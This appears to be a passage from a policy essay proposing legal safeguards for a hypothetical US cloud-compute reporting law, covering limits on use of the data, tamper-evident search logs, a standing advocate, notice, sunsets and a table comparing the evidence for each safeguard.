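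Lu's distinction between usage figures and subjective assessments suggests a short form listing the customer's name and owners, the type and number of chips, the dates and the payment. An operator that suspected a crime could still report it separately, if a named employee set out the facts. Officials would lose some early hints, and a customer could still hide its owners behind shell companies. To address the use of shell companies, Egan and Heim suggested spot checks by a government team, which seem better than asking operators to guess.

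Now suppose BIS writes privately to the operator that proper checks include recording the traffic between a customer's chips. Egan and Heim thought patterns in this traffic might show whether a customer is training a model or running one. The startup could read the whole law without learning that the operator was recording this traffic.

To prevent this, the law could make an interpretation binding on a company only after BIS has published the legal rule in it. BIS could leave out names and other facts about the case, but it could not fine an operator for ignoring an unpublished rule. The Freedom of Information Act already stops agencies from using many unpublished interpretations against people, with an exception for anyone who had "actual and timely notice." A private letter gives the operator that notice, so the new law would have to close the exception.

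Berman proposed a similar rule for surveillance, under which court opinions would be public unless the government could justify secrecy. The requirement to publish before enforcing is an inference from the missed deadline for the March 2026 opinion. Officials could miss that deadline without consequence, but here BIS could not enforce its own interpretation until it published it.

BIS would object that it sometimes has to act within days, so the law could let a letter bind its recipient for 30 days while BIS prepares the public version. BIS could also avoid the rule by giving nonbinding advice over the phone, which an operator that needs licenses will probably follow. The operator would therefore need the right to pass such advice on to an outside reviewer without risking a penalty.

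### The analyst's search

The analyst who opens the startup's file on March 16 may be working on an export case or doing a favor for a friend at a competitor, and the file looks the same afterwards either way.

Courts don't always let the government search material whenever it likes just because it obtained the material lawfully, though BIS could argue that it may do so with this file. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court required a warrant to search a phone that police had lawfully seized during an arrest. Goitein cites a December 2024 decision in which a district judge held that some searches of Section 702 data were unconstitutional, although the surveillance court considers such searches lawful. A foreign startup generally has no Fourth Amendment rights, so the limits on searching its file would have to be in the statute.

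Berman would bar the FBI from searching for Americans in large batches and allow searches for them only in full investigations, which need a factual basis. The surveillance court already requires written reasons for these searches. BIS could require an analyst to enter a reason and the number of an open export case before the file appears. That would stop analysts from looking out of casual curiosity, but one doing someone a favor could still enter the number of a real case.

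BIS would also need a log that nobody can quietly rewrite. Each entry would record who searched, when, for what and why, and where the results went. The software would then combine the entry with the "fingerprint" of the previous one to make a new fingerprint, a short string of characters:

fingerprint 4,102 = H(entry 4,102, fingerprint 4,101)

H is a hash function, a public formula whose output, the fingerprint, changes completely if anyone alters a single letter of the input. Every evening BIS would send the latest fingerprint to the GAO. If someone at BIS deleted entry 4,102 a week later, the fingerprints after it would no longer match the GAO's copies. The GAO would learn nothing about the searches from the fingerprints themselves.

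Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described this kind of chain in 1991. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018), Frankle, Park and colleagues proposed a related public record for secret surveillance orders. The best evidence that such logs work comes from the web, where they record the certificates that prove a site's identity. In 2015 Google used these logs to discover that the security company Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission.

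But Google knew which certificates it had asked for. An auditor at the GAO would see nothing odd about a search for the startup, and the log cannot show that the analyst's stated reason is false. Random checks help only with frequent abuse. Suppose BIS runs 2,000 searches in a year, ten of them improper, and auditors examine 200 at random. The chance that they miss all ten is about:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

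They would therefore find at least one improper search about 65 percent of the time. If there were only one, they would miss it nine times out of ten. They could improve their chances by examining every search that led to no further work on the case. They could also add fake customers to the database, since an honest analyst would rarely have a reason to open those files. Computer security teams sometimes do this to catch intruders.

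The FBI's untracked searches point to a worse problem, because a log can't be relied on if even one tool bypasses it. The database would have to release a file only after the log had recorded the request, even when the request came from an automatic matching program. An administrator with a backup copy might still read files without being logged unless BIS encrypted the backups and controlled the keys through the same system.

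The software would be fairly cheap, but auditors' time would not. Berman wanted the PCLOB to audit surveillance programs regularly and all searches to stop after a systemic violation until the agency fixed it. This rule would give BIS a strong reason to be careful, but a stop would also interrupt searches for real smugglers. BIS would be tempted to call every violation isolated to avoid a stop. A fixed trigger, such as an invalid reason in 2 percent of audited searches, would make that harder.

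### A request from another agency

In April an immigration official asks BIS for the startup's file because its chief engineer has applied for a visa. Surveillance law has a close precedent. Goitein told the Senate that the 2024 law lets agencies search Section 702 data to vet foreigners who want to travel to the United States, even if nothing about them is suspicious. The government issued more than 11 million visas in 2024. The law also added international drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence.

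The cloud-reporting law could list the permitted uses of the files, such as enforcing export controls and investigating a few named crimes, and forbid all others. The ban would apply to every agency that later received the data. If an official used the file to refuse the engineer's visa, the government would have to reconsider the application without it.

Some supporters of customer checks would dislike a fixed list of purposes. Egan and Heim called their scheme a "flexible foundation" and suggested that it could later be used to enforce safety and cybersecurity standards. The list would mainly stop officials from adding purposes on their own, since Congress could still add them by a public vote.

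Tax law suggests that listing the permitted uses of data may not prevent other uses, but does give people a law to sue under. Since 1976 it has barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing tax information except for purposes that Congress has listed. In 2025 the IRS nevertheless gave immigration authorities the addresses of tens of thousands of people. One federal judge had refused to block the arrangement that May, but another ruled in November that the sharing was probably illegal.

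They could sue only because they knew about the sharing, but the startup would not know about a copied file. The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, which Congress passed after *Miller*, has a useful rule for this. An agency that passes a customer's bank records to another agency must generally certify in writing why the other agency needs them, and must normally tell the customer within 14 days. The act has large exceptions, including one for the reports that banks must file by law. A cloud-reporting law would therefore need its own extended version of this rule, which nobody seems to have proposed for compute.

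The other agency may often not need the file. Egan and Heim suggested that providers could use "private set intersection" to find customers who split their orders. BIS and another agency could use it too. Each would scramble the names on its list with a secret key, exchange lists, and scramble the other's entries again. The order in which the two keys are applied doesn't matter, so a name on both lists ends up as the same string, while the other names stay unreadable. The method easily misses a name that the agencies spell differently. It also would not have helped the startup, since two different investors with the same name would still match.

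An agency could also avoid the law by buying the information. According to Goitein, agency lawyers argue that *Carpenter* requires a warrant only when the government compels a company to disclose location records, so agencies can buy them without one. A declassified 2023 report found that intelligence agencies were not tracking the commercial data they had acquired. If the Malaysian operator hired an outside firm to research the startup's owners, that firm might be able to sell its findings to anyone. The list of permitted uses would have to cover purchased customer data too.

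### The order to cut off the startup

Egan and Heim wanted the government to be able to make a provider pause or end service to a customer that breaks the rules. BIS uses such a power on May 4, and the operator tells the startup only that it has a capacity problem. At the earlier assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the startup loses access to this much computing every day:

900 × 24 × $2.50 = $54,000

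A standing advocate could have caught the mistake before the order took effect. Berman proposed that an amicus with access to all the relevant material represent the target whenever the government wants to use traditional FISA surveillance on an American. Berman argues that such an amicus could have asked about Carter Page's relationship with the CIA. Goitein supports the latest version of the Lee-Leahy amendment, which would also let amici ask for an appeal.

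For cloud customers, the advocate would work in a permanent office and receive every proposed order five working days in advance, along with BIS's whole file. A federal judge would then approve or refuse the order. No judge approves such decisions under present export law. The advocate would see that the startup's only link to Shenzhen was a name, and could look up the investor in Singapore's company register without alerting anyone.

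BIS might leave its own doubts out of the file. The advocate could use the search log to see which other records BIS had looked at and ask for them. Amici have changed few known surveillance decisions, but they have often lacked the underlying material, so their record is only a rough guide to how well this advocate would do.

The cost depends on the number of orders. If there were 100 a year and each took two days, the advocate's office would need 200 working days, or about one full-time lawyer. With 5,000 orders a year, it would need about 45 lawyers. BIS or Congress could weaken the office by understaffing it.

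Officials would also complain about the delay. The law could let urgent orders take effect at once and have a judge review them within three working days, as in Britain's system for urgent interception warrants. BIS might then call too many orders urgent, so it would have to publish how often it used the urgent procedure.

The startup could correct the mistake more easily than the advocate could, because it knows its own investor. Once its service stops, it knows that something is wrong, so there is much less reason to keep the decision secret. That day, BIS could send it the reason and the unclassified evidence, as the court in *Ralls* required for an American company that was about to lose its property. The startup would have 20 days to answer, the same time BIS gives license applicants. If it needed all 20 days to prove who its investor was, it would lose about $1.1 million of computing,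 so it would have good reason to answer sooner.

Notice could come later for customers who keep their service. A customer above a published threshold already knows that the operator has reported it, but it doesn't know when an analyst searches its file or another agency gets a copy. Federal law on criminal wiretaps normally requires notice within 90 days after the surveillance ends, though a judge can postpone it. BIS could follow the same schedule, counting from the first search or transfer, although applying the wiretap rule to compute is an inference.

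The government's best objection is that one smuggling network may use a dozen shell companies, and notice to one would warn the rest. A judge could extend the delay for that reason, but a judge who heard only from BIS might extend it every time. The advocate could oppose extensions, and the notice could go out automatically unless the judge extended the delay. Operators would probably want the government to send the notice, since they would rather not tell a paying customer it is under investigation.

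### What BIS would publish

At the end of the year, BIS publishes exact counts of its own actions, including searches, files shared with other agencies, urgent orders and postponed notices. It counts each name as a separate search, so an analyst who checks 3,000 names at once adds 3,000 searches to the total. BIS counts automatic comparisons separately.

Figures about customers need more care. If BIS cut off only one customer that year, the exact number could help a competitor confirm a rumor about the startup, so BIS would write "fewer than five."

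For total compute, BIS could borrow a test from statistical agencies called the p-percent rule. Suppose five customers use 5, 3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 × 10²⁶ operations, for a total of 8.4 × 10²⁶. The second-largest customer subtracts its own use:

8.4 × 10²⁶ − 3 × 10²⁶ = 5.4 × 10²⁶

This is only 8 percent above the largest customer's true figure. With a 10 percent limit, BIS would withhold the total because a rival could estimate the largest customer's use too closely. The public would then know how BIS behaved but little about how much computing it monitored. The idea of combining these rules for cloud reporting is an inference, although ranges and counts of searches are both already familiar from surveillance.

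### When the law expires

The invented law expires after five years. If it copied Section 702, the operator might have to keep reporting for months afterwards.

A complete sunset would end every reporting duty, private letter and restriction on the same day, and BIS would have to lock the files it already held. This goes further than any sunset in the surveillance laws and is inferred from what happened in 2026. Officials would say it could ruin investigations in progress. A judge could let them keep the files for a named investigation, but for no more than six months. The exception for older investigations when Section 215 lapsed had no such limit.

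*A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that some lawmakers feared a gap in intelligence if Section 702 lapsed and companies went to court and stopped cooperating. A complete sunset of cloud reporting would deliberately create such a gap, to make officials negotiate before the deadline. But Congress might fail to agree and let the reporting end, even if it was useful and well run.

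The president might also keep collecting records under another power. When Section 215 was about to lapse in 2020, Senator Richard Burr, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned that the president could "do all of this without Congress's permission" under an executive order. Goitein suspects that something like this happened, because the government made no serious effort to renew the provision. She notes that FISA's rule against using other powers covers only "electronic surveillance," a technical term that leaves out many kinds of records. A similar rule in the cloud law would have to cover customer records however the government got them, though a president might still claim constitutional authority to ignore it.

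### If the reviewers lose their jobs

Berman wanted Congress to extend the PCLOB's mandate from counterterrorism to all of national security, which would probably let the board review BIS's use of the files. But the board could lose its members again, so the most important figures should not depend on the board.

The law could require BIS to send its data to both the board and the GAO. Every June, the GAO would publish a fixed set of tables in a format that security officials had approved once in advance. Board members would add their judgments and dissents, but the tables would be published even if the president had dismissed the members. This arrangement is also an inference, based on the dismissals of January 2025.

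If BIS refused to send the data, the GAO would publish empty tables, and Congress would at least know that something was wrong. Letting the GAO shut down the database until BIS complied would probably be unconstitutional. In *Bowsher v. Synar*, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the comptroller general, who heads the GAO, decide on budget cuts that the president then had to carry out.

### Objections to the whole package

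The government would say that these safeguards mostly protect foreign companies, some of which may be helping a rival's military. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the November rule is meant to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips. Every hearing gives a smuggler more time to train one. This is a serious drawback, but urgent orders would reduce it, because the smuggler would lose its chips before the hearing. Mistakes also do harm, since customers like the startup may rent from a supplier that does not use American chips.

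Providers would worry more about paperwork. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial companies spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022. They expected customer checks for compute to cost far less, because their threshold would affect only a few customers of a few large providers. Low costs are less certain at 12,000,000 TPP, a threshold that also covers startups and smaller data centers. Operators could reduce their work by spreading a customer's chips across separate sites. Morrison Foerster already advises operators to assess whether their sites count as linked under the November rule and whether to separate the computing for Chinese-headquartered companies.

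Providers have also made promises to their customers. Lu says that Microsoft, Amazon and Google offer confidential computing, which can keep even the provider from seeing a customer's data while the chips process it. A form limited to usage figures would not break those promises. Providers might also welcome the limits on what BIS can do with the form, because of the same promises.

They would like the penalties less, but a reporting law probably needs them. Egan and Heim note that banks mostly ignored their reporting duties until 1985, when the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reports rose sharply. Fining operators only for missing reports would push them to report everyone, as it has pushed banks. The law could also fine operators that repeatedly reported customers below the threshold. An auditor could check the reports against the customers' bills.

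| What could go wrong | Safeguard | Where the idea comes from | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials use the file for visas or other new purposes | Permitted uses listed in the statute, with a ban on all others | Tax and bank privacy law; extending it to compute is an inference | Moderate: it gives people grounds to sue, but agencies still test the limits |
| A private letter changes what operators must record | No binding interpretation without a public version | Berman, for court opinions; the limit on enforcement is an inference | Weak: similar rules have exceptions, and officials have missed publication deadlines |
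| Nobody questions BIS's evidence | Standing advocate with the whole file | Berman and Goitein, for surveillance | Limited: amici have sometimes changed results, usually without the full file |
| The customer cannot correct a mistake | Notice, delayed if necessary, and a right to answer | Criminal wiretap law and *Ralls*; inference for compute | Moderate: delayed notice is routine in criminal cases, but it may not change the decision |
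| An analyst misuses the file | Written reasons, a tamper-evident log and outside audits | Berman, for reasons and audits; Frankle, Park and colleagues, for public records of secret orders | Strong for detecting changes to the log; weak for detecting false reasons |
| The public cannot tell how BIS uses the files | Exact counts of official conduct; ranges for small groups of customers | Surveillance statistics; the combination is an inference | Moderate: the FBI's counts showed a large decline but left out untracked searches |
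| Reporting continues after the law expires | Sunset that also ends existing orders | Inference from the 2026 lapse of Section 702 | Untested: ordinary sunsets have a mixed record |
| The president dismisses the reviewers | Fixed tables that the GAO publishes every year | Inference from the PCLOB dismissals | Weak: a staff report appeared in 2026, but nobody has tried this arrangement |
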